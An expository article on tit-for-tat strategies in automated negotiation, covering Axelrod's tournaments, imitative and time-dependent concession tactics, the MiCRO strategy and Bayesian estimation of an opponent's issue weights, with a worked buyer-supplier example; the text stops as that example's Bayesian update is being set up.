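# Tit-for-tat in automated negotiation and Bayesian estimation of the opponent's priorities

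## From the repeated prisoner's dilemma to bargaining over several issues

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that bargain with each other or with people. Such a program, or agent, starts from its user's preferences and exchanges proposals with another party until they reach a deal or the negotiation fails. One of the simplest rules an agent can follow is tit-for-tat, which means matching each concession with one of similar size and conceding nothing when the other party concedes nothing. This is easy to apply when price is the only issue, since every dollar the seller gives up goes to the buyer. It is harder with several issues. A supplier that offers earlier delivery may be giving up a lot or almost nothing, and the buyer, who sees only the offer, cannot tell which without some idea of the supplier's priorities. Many agents therefore estimate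 those priorities from the offers they receive, often using Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

### Tit-for-tat and its record

Tit-for-tat became famous through research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), used these payoffs: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 point each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 5 points for the defector and 0 for the other. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet both score less if both defect than if both cooperate. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate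 in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails when the players do not know which round will be the last.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's previous move. How well it deters defection depends on how much future rounds count. If each round is worth a fraction w of the one before it, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + ... = 3/(1 − w) points. A player who always defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w), which beats steady cooperation only if w is below 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²), which beats steady cooperation only if w is below 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither of these strategies beats steady cooperation, no other does. With these payoffs,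 nobody can gain by exploiting a tit-for-tat player if w is at least 2/3.

Axelrod also tested the strategy in a round-robin tournament, for which he invited game theorists to submit programs. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest of the fourteen entries and scored the most points. It won again in a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from people who all knew the result of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It is "nice", meaning that it never defects first, which avoids needless conflict. It is provocable, meaning that it punishes a defection at once. It is forgiving, since it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. It is also clear enough for the other player to work out what it is doing and adapt.

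Later work has made the victory look less general. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original Fortran code of the second tournament's entries and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit-for-tat but can escape cycles of mutual retaliation, won another 31%. The entries cooperated 75% of the time on average, which favored reciprocators. When 209 other strategies were added, for a total of 272, Borufsen's was the highest-ranked original entry, in sixteenth place. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead in the original contest when each move had a 1% chance of being reversed. A single reversal is enough to make two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating against each other.

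In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat), Seale and Colman (2015) objected to the scoring. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, and it comes last of fifteen, counting Axelrod's random program, if the first tournament is ranked by matches won. When Rapoport and colleagues regrouped the same fifteen programs into every possible two-stage tournament, with three groups of five and a final, tit-for-tat won 11% of them. The objection about matches won is much weaker in bargaining, because a supplier wants a profitable contract and does not particularly need to profit more than the buyer. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which other programs are playing, and this is just as true of negotiating agents.

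### Alternating offers and additive utility

Automated negotiation usually follows the alternating-offers protocol, in which two parties take turns. On each turn, a party may accept the other's latest offer, make a new one, or walk away. The session ends when a party accepts or leaves, or at a deadline. Aydoğan, Festen and Hindriks (2017) set out a version for more than two parties, which the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament for negotiating programs, used in 2015.

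An offer is a complete proposed agreement. It gives one value to every issue, that is, to every item the parties have to settle. Each party judges offers by a utility function, and most research assumes an additive one:

U = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here eᵢ is the party's evaluation function for issue i, which scores each possible value of the issue from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the issue weight, the share of total utility that depends on issue i. The weights sum to 1, so utility also runs from 0 to 1. The formula cannot represent interactions between issues, so an early delivery date adds the same amount to a party's utility whatever the price.

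Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, took this model from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa and adapted it to agents that buy and sell services. Their test case was British Telecom's procedure for quoting a customer the cost of a network. At one step, an agent buys a credit check on the customer from one of several outside suppliers, and the agent and supplier must agree on the price, the quality, the completion time and the penalty for breach of contract. Faratin and colleagues assumed that client and supplier have opposed interests on every issue they negotiate. When both want the same thing on an issue, they can set it to the value they prefer without bargaining.

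Raiffa had shown how to compute an optimal agreement from two additive utility functions. Faratin and colleagues pointed out that this requires both parties to disclose their functions, which competitors may be reluctant to do. In their setting, neither party knows the other's utilities, constraints or way of reasoning, or even whether there is a deal both would accept.

That last question turns on the reservation values. A party's reservation value is the lowest utility it will accept in an agreement, normally what it can get without one. Among the offers that satisfy both parties' reservation values, theorists single out a few as benchmarks:

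- The Pareto frontier consists of the offers that nobody can improve for one party without making the other worse off.
- The Nash point, after the mathematician John Nash, is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no agreement.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky point, after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, is the agreement on the frontier that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, where "possible" means without pushing the other party below its reservation value.

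### A buyer and a supplier

Take a buyer and a supplier who have to settle a price and a delivery date. The buyer wants a low price and early delivery, the supplier a high price and a late date. Delivery matters more to the buyer, who puts a weight of 2/3 on it and 1/3 on price. The supplier's weights are the reverse. Write an offer as (x, y), where x is the share of the price range that goes to the supplier and y is the supplier's share of the delivery range, each in steps of 0.25. The offer (1, 0) then means the highest price and the earliest delivery. There are 25 possible offers, with these utilities:

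Supplier: 2x/3 + y/3

Buyer: (1 − x)/3 + 2(1 − y)/3

No agreement gives each party 0.

| Offer (x, y) | Supplier's utility | Buyer's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| (1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

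Splitting the difference on both issues, at (0.5, 0.5), gives each party 1/2, but both can do better. If the supplier takes another 0.25 of the price range and gives up 0.25 of the delivery range, it gains 1/6 on price and loses 1/12 on delivery. The buyer loses 1/12 on price and gains 1/6 on delivery, so each is 1/12 better off. They can make the same exchange from any offer with x below 1 and y above 0, so none of those offers is on the Pareto frontier. The frontier consists of the other nine offers, in which the supplier gets the whole price range or the buyer gets the whole delivery range.

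The Nash point has to be one of the nine. When y is 0, the product of the utilities is (2x/3)(1 − x/3), which rises until x = 1. When x is 1, the product is (2 + y)/3 times 2(1 − y)/3, which falls as y grows. The maximum is therefore at (1, 0), where each party gets 2/3 and the product is 4/9. This is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, since each party's largest possible gain is 1 and (1, 0) is the only offer on the frontier that gives both the same share of it.

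The two benchmarks coincide here because the example is symmetrical. If the buyer could fall back on another supplier whose terms were worth 1/2, the Nash point would move to (0.75, 0). The Kalai-Smorodinsky point would move further in the buyer's favour, to a price share of about 0.64, which falls between two steps of the grid.

### From cooperating to conceding

A tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma copies the other player's last move. A bargainer cannot do this literally, because a supplier that repeats the buyer's latest offer has accepted it. Designers of negotiating agents therefore replace cooperation with concession, which means making a new offer that is worth less to the party making it than its previous offer. Holding firm or asking for more replaces defection. But concessions vary in size. From (1, 1), the supplier can give up 1/12 by moving one step on delivery, 1/6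 by moving one step on price, or much more. To be provocable and forgiving, an agent must now decide how much to concede in response to the other party, and there are several formulas for matching one concession with another.

The two settings also differ in when players receive payoffs. In the repeated game, players receive them every round, so a player who loses points to a defection can make the defector lose points in the next. In a negotiation, the parties receive payoffs only once, from the final agreement, so a rejected concession by itself changes neither side's payoff. Axelrod assumed that neither player could leave the game, but either party can leave a negotiation. Acceptance also ends the session, so neither party can retaliate afterwards.

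A known deadline also brings back the last-round problem. Suppose the supplier makes the final offer and asks for (1, 0.75). However generous the buyer has been, it does better to accept, for a utility of 1/6, than to refuse and get 0. A reciprocating agent, one whose concessions depend on its opponent's, can punish such behaviour only by withholding concessions. Close to the deadline, this hurts both sides because each gets nothing if the talks fail.

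The feature of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is hardest to replace in bargaining is that each player can plainly see whether the other cooperated. Axelrod's players need to know very little else about each other. Their payoffs need not be equal, or even comparable, as long as each player ranks the four outcomes in the right order. As an example of a sophisticated strategy, Axelrod mentioned one that models the other player's behaviour and chooses its moves by Bayesian analysis. Tit-for-tat won without such a model because it only needs to know whether the other player cooperated on the previous move, which is always visible.

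In a negotiation over several issues, a party can't directly see whether its opponent has conceded. Suppose the supplier moves from an offer of (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75). It has lowered its price by half the price range and asked for somewhat later delivery in return. Its own utility falls from 5/6 to 7/12, a concession of a quarter of the whole scale, but the buyer's utility stays at 1/3. A buyer that judges by its own utility sees no concession and, if it plays tit-for-tat, concedes nothing in return. It can just as easily make the opposite mistake. When the supplier moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), both utilities rise by 1/12, so the buyer rewards the move as a concession even though the supplier has demanded more for itself.

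Misreadings of the first sort resemble the noise in the simulations by Knight and colleagues, since in both cases a cooperative move looks like a defection and provokes one. The misreadings may do more harm, because the simulations flipped moves at random, whereas a buyer who is wrong about the supplier's weights will misread the same kind of move every time.

The designer of a tit-for-tat negotiator must decide what counts as a nice move. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, distinguished two meanings: the opponent gives up some of its own utility, or it offers the agent more utility. The agent can repay either kind of move by giving up some of its own utility or by increasing the opponent's, which makes four versions of tit-for-tat. Three of them require an estimate of the opponent's utility function, and Baarslag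 and colleagues considered such estimates inherently unreliable. The fourth needs only the agent's own utility function, because the agent measures how much better the latest offer is for itself and gives up some of its own utility in return.

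## Matching concessions without knowing the opponent's preferences

The best-known rules for matching concessions are the three "imitative" tactics defined by Faratin and colleagues, all versions of tit-for-tat. In their model, a tactic proposes a value for one issue, such as price, based on either the time left, another resource that is running out, or the opponent's previous offers. Imitative tactics use the opponent's offers. For example, an agent might compare the last two prices it received and change its own price accordingly. It does not need to know what either price is worth to the opponent, and all it needs from its own utility function is whether it prefers high or low values. In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings recommended imitation for agents under no great pressure to reach a deal, because it protects them from exploitation.

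### Time-dependent tactics

The main alternative to imitation is to concede on a schedule. A time-dependent tactic sets an agent's demand from elapsed time alone. For a buyer whose acceptable prices run from min to max, the offer at time t is

price = min + α(t) × (max − min)

In the polynomial version of the tactic,

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

Here T is the agent's deadline, κ sets the opening offer and β controls the shape of the concession curve. A seller uses 1 − α(t) in place of α(t), so its price starts high and falls. At the deadline, α is 1 and the agent offers the worst price it would accept.

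If β is below 1, the tactic is a Boulware tactic, which concedes little until the deadline is close. If β is above 1, it is a Conceder tactic, which makes most of its concessions early. For example, a buyer that opens at 100 and can go up to 250 will offer about 105 halfway to the deadline if β is 0.2, 175 if β is 1, and about 206 if β is 2.

An agent using a time-dependent tactic concedes on a schedule that ignores the opponent, so it keeps conceding to someone who concedes nothing. Lee and Chang (2008) criticized this in *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, and added that a Boulware agent is likely to anger an opponent who has already conceded a lot. They advised against using time-dependent tactics alone.

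### Three ways to copy a concession

For the imitative tactics, let a be the last value the agent proposed for an issue and a′ the value it will propose next. Let b(k) be the latest value it received and b(k − 1) the one before.

Relative tit-for-tat copies the proportional change:

a′ = a × b(k − 1) / b(k)

If a buyer raises its offer from 120 to 140, a seller asking 200 lowers its price to 200 × 120/140, or about 171. An agent can also match the change its opponent made δ steps ago instead of the latest one.

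Random absolute tit-for-tat copies the amount and adds or subtracts a random whole number R, which lies between 0 and a chosen maximum:

a′ = a + b(k − 1) − b(k) ± R

In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a client opens at £10 and a service provider at £25. When the client raises its offer by £2, the provider lowers its price by £2, to £23. The random term helps agents escape local minima, such as a standstill in which each side copies the other's refusal to move.

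Averaged tit-for-tat looks back over a window of γ steps:

a′ = a × b(k − γ) / b(k)

This is relative tit-for-tat when the window is one step. The name is misleading for longer windows, because the formula applies the change over the whole window on every turn without dividing it by the number of steps. The agent therefore matches each concession several times. Suppose a buyer has offered 100, 110, 120 and 130, and γ is 3. A seller asking 270 drops to 270 × 100/130, or about 208. If it had responded to the average proportional change per step, it would have dropped only to about 247.

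If any of these formulas gives a value beyond the agent's limit, the agent proposes the limit. None of them works until the opponent has made enough offers to compare, so the agent needs another rule for its first moves. The agent can also combine tactics by taking a weighted average of their values. It might mostly imitate at first, then give more weight to a time-dependent tactic as the deadline approaches.

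### Who gains when percentages match

Relative tit-for-tat favours the party that wants the lower number, because it matches concessions proportionally and a proportional change to a larger number is a larger amount. Suppose a seller asks 50 and a buyer offers 10. If the seller drops to 45, a buyer using the tactic multiplies its offer by 50/45 and moves to 11.11, so the seller has given up 5 and received 1.11. If instead the buyer moves first, from 10 to 11, a seller using the tactic multiplies its price by 10/11 and drops to 45.45, so the buyer has given up 1 and received 4.55.

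Lee and Chang worked out where this leads. Call the seller's prices a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the buyer's b₁, b₂, b₃. If the seller begins to match in the third round, its price is a₂b₁/b₂. In the fourth, it multiplies this by b₂/b₃, which gives a₂b₁/b₃. The intermediate offers keep cancelling, so in round k the seller asks

aₖ = a₂b₁ / bₖ₋₁

The product of the seller's price and the buyer's previous offer therefore stays constant. The two prices can meet only near √(a₂b₁), the geometric mean of the two starting prices. If the starting prices differ, this is less than the price halfway between them.

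In Lee and Chang's example, the seller asks 300 and then 290, while the buyer opens at 100 and adds 10 in every round. The seller's next prices are 264, 242 and 223, and in round nine the buyer accepts 171. This is close to 170, the geometric mean of 290 and 100, and well below 200, the midpoint of the two opening offers. By the time the seller has come down by 100 to the midpoint, the buyer has gone up by only 45. With averaged tit-for-tat over a window of three steps, the seller does even worse, dropping to 130 by round seven, when the buyer accepts. A buyer that uses relative tit-for-tat benefits from the same arithmetic, as long as it does not concede too much before it starts matching. Bahrammirzaee, Chohra and Madani (2013), in *An Adaptive Approach for Decision Making Tactics in Automated Negotiation*, later reformulated the imitative tactics in terms of percentage changes, aiming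 to make agents more prudent when they have incomplete information.

The advantage also depends on whether the parties express their offers as prices or as discounts. Suppose they negotiate the discount from a list price of 60. The seller's cut from 50 to 45 raises the discount from 10 to 15. The buyer, who was asking for a discount of 50, multiplies it by 10/15 and now asks for 33.3. This is a price offer of 26.7, compared with 11.11 when the same tactic was applied to the price. Absolute tit-for-tat gives the same offer either way, since a price cut of 5 is also a discount increase of 5.

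Lee and Chang proved that applying the percentages to the agent's own utility instead of to prices puts the matching agent at a disadvantage whether it is buying or selling, at least when one party's gain is always the other's loss. This happens because the agent's own offers are worth a lot to it and the opponent's offers very little. Say the agent demands a utility of 0.8 and the opponent's first offer is worth 0.2 to it. If the opponent improves this to 0.32, a concession of 0.12, the agent multiplies its demand by 0.2/0.32 and drops to 0.5, a concession of 0.3.

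### When matching agents stall

Sierra and colleagues proved that two agents that concede on a schedule will always agree on a single issue if their acceptable ranges overlap and they have the same deadline, because both reach their limits at the end. They also considered an agent that concedes on a schedule against one that uses relative tit-for-tat, which keeps the product of the two sides' offers constant. Suppose the seller follows a schedule down to its minimum price m while the buyer matches its concessions. If P is the product of the two opening offers, the buyer's offer will have risen to P/m when the seller reaches m. They can agree if P/m is at least m, which means that P must be at least m². With opening offers of 300 and 100, P is 30,000, so the seller's minimum can be no higher than about 173. The published proposition reverses this inequality, which would mean that the parties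 agree only if the buyer's last offer is still below the seller's minimum.

When both agents match concessions, no schedule forces a deal, and Sierra and colleagues noted that two tit-for-tat agents might negotiate forever unless there is a time limit. Suppose both agents use absolute tit-for-tat with no random term, and the seller opens at 300 and the buyer at 100. If the seller's second price is 290, the buyer goes to 110, the seller to 280, the buyer to 120, and they meet at 200. If the seller repeats 300, the buyer repeats 100, and neither ever moves. If the seller raises its price to 310, the buyer drops to 90, and they move apart until they reach their limits. The outcome depends entirely on the seller's second price, which the tactic does not determine. Adding a random term or giving some weight to a time-dependent tactic can restart the process.

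With several issues, even a generous first move may not be enough. Lee and Chang had agents match concessions in utility instead of price, as in the version of tit-for-tat that needs only the agent's own utility function. Each agent lowers the utility it demands by as much as the opponent's latest offer raised its utility, and may then propose any offer that gives it roughly the new amount. Such an agent can mistake a sincere concession for a small one and give little in return. The opponent then responds with an even smaller concession.

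### Imitation against other tactics

Faratin and colleagues tested their tactics in simulated negotiations over a single issue, and the results indicated that the time available strongly influences how agents behave. Matos, Sierra and Jennings, in *Determining Successful Negotiation Strategies*, extended this to three issues and let the agents evolve. They had each of 100 buyers negotiate with each of 100 sellers. An agent's score was the utility of its deal minus the utility it would have got from a deal that both sides valued equally, with a deduction for the number of messages exchanged. Agents with higher scores were more likely to pass on their settings, such as β or δ, to the next generation, with some recombination and random mutation. In the first set of experiments, each side used only one kind of tactic.

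A resource-dependent tactic, which concedes as messages accumulate, did best for both buyers and sellers. When deadlines were short, it averaged −0.05 for buyers and −0.03 for sellers. Random absolute tit-for-tat came second, with −0.23 and −0.21, and Boulware came last, with −0.33 and −0.38, because it made few deals. When deadlines were long, all three imitative tactics finished behind the resource-dependent tactic and Conceder. Only Boulware and resource-dependent agents exploited the imitators, which in turn exploited Conceders.

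The second place is less impressive than it looks, because many of the imitative agents had stopped imitating. Over the generations, they evolved longer delays before copying an offer. In a short negotiation, the opponent had made no offer old enough to copy, so the agents used their default rule for first moves, which happened to be fairly tough. With long deadlines, they had more opportunity to imitate and placed lower.

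Lee and Chang compared tactics in more detail by simulating negotiations over two issues on which the parties had opposed interests. They varied each issue weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and used several shapes of evaluation function, which gave 26,244 scenarios. In each scenario, they tried all 36 pairings of six tactics, with a limit of 200 rounds. "Linear" in the table is the time-dependent tactic with β equal to 1.

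| Tactic | Average utility when a deal was reached | Average rounds to a deal | Deals reached against the same tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.703 | 151 | 100% |
| Random absolute tit-for-tat | 0.679 | 68 | 58.4% |
| Linear | 0.599 | 82 | 100% |
| Relative tit-for-tat | 0.589 | 54 | 76.6% |
| Conceder | 0.524 | 58 | 100% |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | 0.477 | 42 | 99.9% |

Lee and Chang considered absolute tit-for-tat the most promising of the six. Its deals were on average more efficient and more equal than Boulware's, and it took less than half as many rounds. When it made the first offer against a Boulware agent, it averaged 0.727 and the Boulware agent averaged 0.498. Two absolute tit-for-tat agents that reached a deal got about 0.63 each, the best result for any tactic paired with itself.

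However, these averages exclude failed negotiations. When two absolute matchers negotiated with each other, more than 40% of their negotiations failed, even though a deal was always possible. Counting failures as 0 lowers the tactic's average across all six opponents from 0.679 to about 0.60, no better than conceding at a constant rate. Boulware's average stays at 0.703 because it always reached a deal. Relative and averaged tit-for-tat failed less often when both sides used the same tactic, because conceding too much makes deadlock less likely, though it also loses the conceder utility in each deal.

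### Counting offers instead of measuring them

The MiCRO strategy, which Dave de Jonge introduced in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022), is a form of tit-for-tat in which the agent reciprocates the opponent's willingness to make new offers, so it does not need to know how large a concession is. The agent lists all possible offers from best to worst for itself and starts with the best. On each turn, it counts how many different offers it has made and how many it has received. If it has made no more than it has received, it proposes the next offer on its list. Otherwise it repeats an old one. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for itself as the next one it is prepared to make, and it never goes below its reservation value.

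In the example with the buyer and the supplier, two MiCRO agents reach the Nash point, (1, 0), without estimating anything about each other. An offer (x, y) gives the supplier a share x of the price range and a share y of the delivery range. The supplier starts at (1, 1), then proposes (1, 0.75), then the two offers worth 10/12 to it, the two worth 9/12, and the three worth 8/12. The buyer starts at (0, 0), and its list has the same sequence of utilities. The offer (1, 0) is among the three worth 8/12 on both lists, so the agents reach it between their seventh and ninth offers, depending on how they order ties. No earlier offer is acceptable to the other side.

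*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that MiCRO also did well against competition agents, performing about as well as most of the leading strategies or better, without any opponent model, machine learning or parameters to tune. The tests used two-party scenarios with additive utility from the early years of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which many researchers still use as a benchmark. MiCRO's success may reflect a weakness in the benchmark as well as the strength of the strategy, and it led to the argument that these scenarios may be too easy. If a program that learns nothing about its opponent can match programs that do, the scenarios are poorly suited to measuring the value of learning.

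A MiCRO agent works its way down its list one offer at a time, so it may need thousands of rounds when four issues with ten possible values each allow 10,000 different offers. That many rounds are feasible for programs but not for a person. Counting the opponent's different offers can also overstate how much it has conceded. If the supplier cared only about price, it could make five different offers at the highest price by changing only the delivery date, and all five would be worth 1 to it. A MiCRO buyer that answered with five offers of its own would have lowered its demand from 1 to 3/4.

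### Two concessions that cost the same

An agent that wants to reach a good deal in a few rounds has to choose its concessions more carefully. Suppose the buyer has opened at (0, 0) and decides to give up 1/6 of its utility. It can do this by raising the price and proposing (0.5, 0), or by accepting a later delivery and proposing (0, 0.25). The supplier gains 1/3 from the higher price but only 1/12 from the later delivery.

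This choice matters even more when both parties match concessions, because the size of each reply depends on how much the previous offer helped the other side. Suppose each party concedes on the issue that matters less to it. The supplier moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.75), which lowers its own utility by 1/12 and raises the buyer's by 1/6. The buyer responds by giving up 1/6 of its own utility on price. Its offer of (0.5, 0) raises the supplier's utility by 1/3. To match that, the supplier would have to give up 1/3, which is more than it has left on delivery, so it concedes the rest of delivery and proposes (1, 0). The buyer accepts, and they reach the Nash point after five offers.

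If each party concedes on the issue that matters more to it, each concession is half the size of the one before. The supplier gives up half the price range, which lowers its own utility by 1/3 and raises the buyer's by 1/6. The buyer matches that gain by accepting a later delivery, which lowers its own utility by 1/6 and raises the supplier's by 1/12. The supplier then has only 1/12 to match, and if it does so on price, the buyer gains 1/24. Even if the issues could be divided without limit, the supplier would never demand less than 5/9, or the buyer less than 7/9. No offer satisfies both demands, so they would fail to agree, although (1, 0) would have given each of them 2/3.

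Both pairs of agents follow the same matching rule with the same utility functions and differ only in which issue they concede on. Some later agents combine matching with an opponent model, an estimate of the other party's utility function, to choose the right issue. Lee and Chang also concluded from the failed negotiations that agents need to predict each other's preferences.

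## Estimating issue weights from offers by Bayes' rule

To estimate a supplier's priorities by Bayes' rule, a buyer starts with several hypotheses about the supplier and gives each a probability. When an offer arrives, the buyer multiplies each probability by the offer's likelihood, which is how probable such an offer would be if the hypothesis were true. The buyer then divides the results by their sum so they add up to 1 again. This raises the probability of hypotheses under which the offer was likely and lowers that of the others.

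### Learning a reservation price

Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, used this rule to estimate a single hidden number, the opponent's reservation price. For a supplier, this is the lowest price it will accept. In their example, a buyer thinks that the supplier's reservation price is either $100 or $90 and gives each a probability of 0.5. It also believes that suppliers in this business usually ask for 17% more than their reservation price. It therefore puts the probability of a $117 asking price at 0.30 if the reservation price is $100, but at only 0.05 if it is $90. When the supplier does ask for $117, the probability of $100 rises to

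(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.857

A buyer that always offers its current estimate of the reservation price would raise its offer from $95 to $98.57.

The buyer needed the assumption about markups to learn this. A supplier can ask for $117 whether its limit is $100 or $90, so a buyer who knew nothing about how suppliers set asking prices would have no reason to favour either hypothesis. Estimating issue weights requires a similar assumption.

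Zeng and Sycara tested their method in 500 simulated negotiations over a single price. Agents that did not learn changed their price by 1.5% per round. The score for a deal was the product of the two parties' shares of the gap between their reservation prices, so an even split earned the maximum of 0.25. When both agents learned, they averaged 0.22 and needed 24 proposals, compared with 0.18 and 34 when neither learned. When only the buyer learned, the average fell to 0.15, the score of a deal in which one side takes about 82% of the gap. The buyer itself did better than when both agents learned, and Zeng and Sycara suspected that it was using its more accurate estimate to take advantage of the supplier.

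A better estimate of the issue weights can help both sides, whereas if price is the only issue, a better estimate can help one side only by making the other worse off.

### From preferences to a list of hypotheses

Ten years later, Hindriks and Tykhonov's *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* extended the approach to a whole utility function over several issues. Their algorithm learns within a single negotiation and needs no records of earlier ones. It therefore has little evidence, since a negotiation typically lasts 5 to 30 moves and a single offer reveals little. Tykhonov's doctoral thesis, *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* (2010), explained that neural networks and genetic algorithms need far more data. Bayes' rule can work with a few offers. It also lowers the probability of a hypothesis gradually instead of discarding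 it after one contradictory offer, which is useful because no opponent will behave exactly as the model assumes.

To learn from so few offers, Hindriks and Tykhonov had to limit the utility functions that the algorithm considers. They first assumed that utility is additive. One of their test scenarios has five issues with five possible values each, which makes 3,125 possible offers. Additivity lets the agent estimate only five weights and 25 evaluation scores instead of a separate utility for every offer, and anything it learns about one salary level applies to every offer with that salary.

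They also replaced exact weights with rankings. Each hypothesis about the weights puts the n issues in order of importance, and the algorithm converts the order into numbers by the formula

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1))

Here rᵢ is the rank of issue i, from 1 for the least important to n for the most important. With four issues, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With two, they are 1/3 and 2/3, the weights of the buyer and the supplier in the running example.

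Hindriks and Tykhonov chose rankings because an agent can usually find good trades without knowing the exact weights. It needs to identify one issue that matters more to itself than to its opponent and another that matters more to the opponent. However, none of the hypotheses fits an opponent with extreme priorities. Suppose the supplier's true weights were 0.9 on price and 0.1 on delivery. A buyer that settled on the ranking with price first would be right to seek concessions on delivery, but it would overestimate their size. One step on delivery lowers this supplier's utility by 0.025, while the formula gives a loss of 0.083. A tit-for-tat agent that matches concessions by the utility the opponent gives up would therefore return more than three times what the supplier conceded.

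The third assumption restricts the evaluation functions to a few simple shapes:

- A falling function gives the highest score to the lowest value, as a buyer would for price.
- A rising function gives the highest score to the highest value, as a seller would for price.
- A triangular function peaks at a value in between and falls off in a straight line on both sides. It might describe the quantity of goods a buyer wants.

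The algorithm can represent other shapes by spreading probability over several functions. For example, suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to a rising function and 1/2 to a triangular one that peaks in the middle of the range and reaches 0 at both ends. The average rises from 0 to 0.75 at the middle, then falls to 0.5 at the top. But further offers tend to concentrate the probability on a single function, even if the mixture was closer to the truth.

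A complete hypothesis combines one ranking with one evaluation function for each issue. If there are m possible functions per issue, there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses. In the running example, price and delivery have five possible values each. With one function peaking at each value, there are 2 × 5² = 50 hypotheses. An agent with no prior information gives them all the same probability, but one that knows something about the field can start with unequal probabilities, for instance by assuming that a seller prefers higher prices.

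### Why offers alone cannot settle the weights

To apply Bayes' rule, the buyer needs the likelihood that the supplier would make a given offer under each hypothesis about the supplier's utility function. The hypothesis gives only the offer's value to the supplier, so the buyer also needs some idea of how much utility the supplier is asking for at that stage.

Suppose the supplier offers (1, 1), (1, 0.75) and (1, 0.5), insisting on the highest price while giving up a quarter of the delivery range each time. If its weights are 2/3 on price and 1/3 on delivery, these offers give it utilities of 1, 0.92 and 0.83. If its weights are the reverse, they give it 1, 0.83 and 0.67. Both are reasonable ways to negotiate, but the supplier concedes twice as fast in the second case. Because the offers are identical, the buyer cannot tell which weights the supplier has unless it has some expectation about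 how fast the supplier concedes.

Assuming that the supplier always concedes would not be enough to estimate its weights. Giving up delivery time lowers the supplier's utility whatever its weights are, provided that delivery matters to it at all. The buyer could learn somewhat more from an offer that trades one issue against the other. If the supplier moved from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75) and this was a concession, half the price range must be worth more to it than a quarter of the delivery range. This implies a price weight above 1/3 but does not narrow it down any further.

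Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore added an assumed concession curve. They supposed that the opponent asks for a utility of

u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t

in round t. The opponent begins with its best possible offer in round 0 and then lowers its demand by 0.05 per round, which brings it to 0.65 after seven rounds. Tykhonov argued that negotiators usually have to make some concessions to reach an agreement, and that negotiations between people typically last no more than seven or eight rounds.

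With this curve, the buyer can infer weights from how fast the supplier moves on each issue. If the supplier gives up a quarter of the delivery range in a round, and the curve puts its loss of utility at 0.05, the weight of delivery must be 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. This is closer to 1/3 than to 2/3, so the offers favour the hypothesis that price matters more. If the buyer had assumed a concession of 0.125 per round, the weight would be 0.5, halfway between the hypotheses, and a still faster curve would have favoured the hypothesis that delivery matters more. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita criticized most existing methods for relying on strong assumptions of this kind, which limit the range of opponents the methods can handle.

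### Updating the probabilities after three offers

Since real opponents will not follow the curve exactly, Hindriks and Tykhonov made the likelihood a normal curve centred on the assumed utility:

P(offer | h) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(u(offer | h) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

Here u(offer | h) is what the offer is worth to the opponent if hypothesis h is true, and σ is the spread of the curve. The likelihood is highest when the two utilities match. It falls to 61% of its maximum when they differ by σ, and to 14% when they differ by 2σ. The factor in front of the exponential is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

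To keep the arithmetic short, assume the buyer already knows that the supplier wants a high price and late delivery. This leaves two hypotheses about the weights. In the price-heavy hypothesis, price has a weight of 2/3 and delivery 1/3. In the delivery-heavy hypothesis, these weights are reversed. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, and σ is 0.1.

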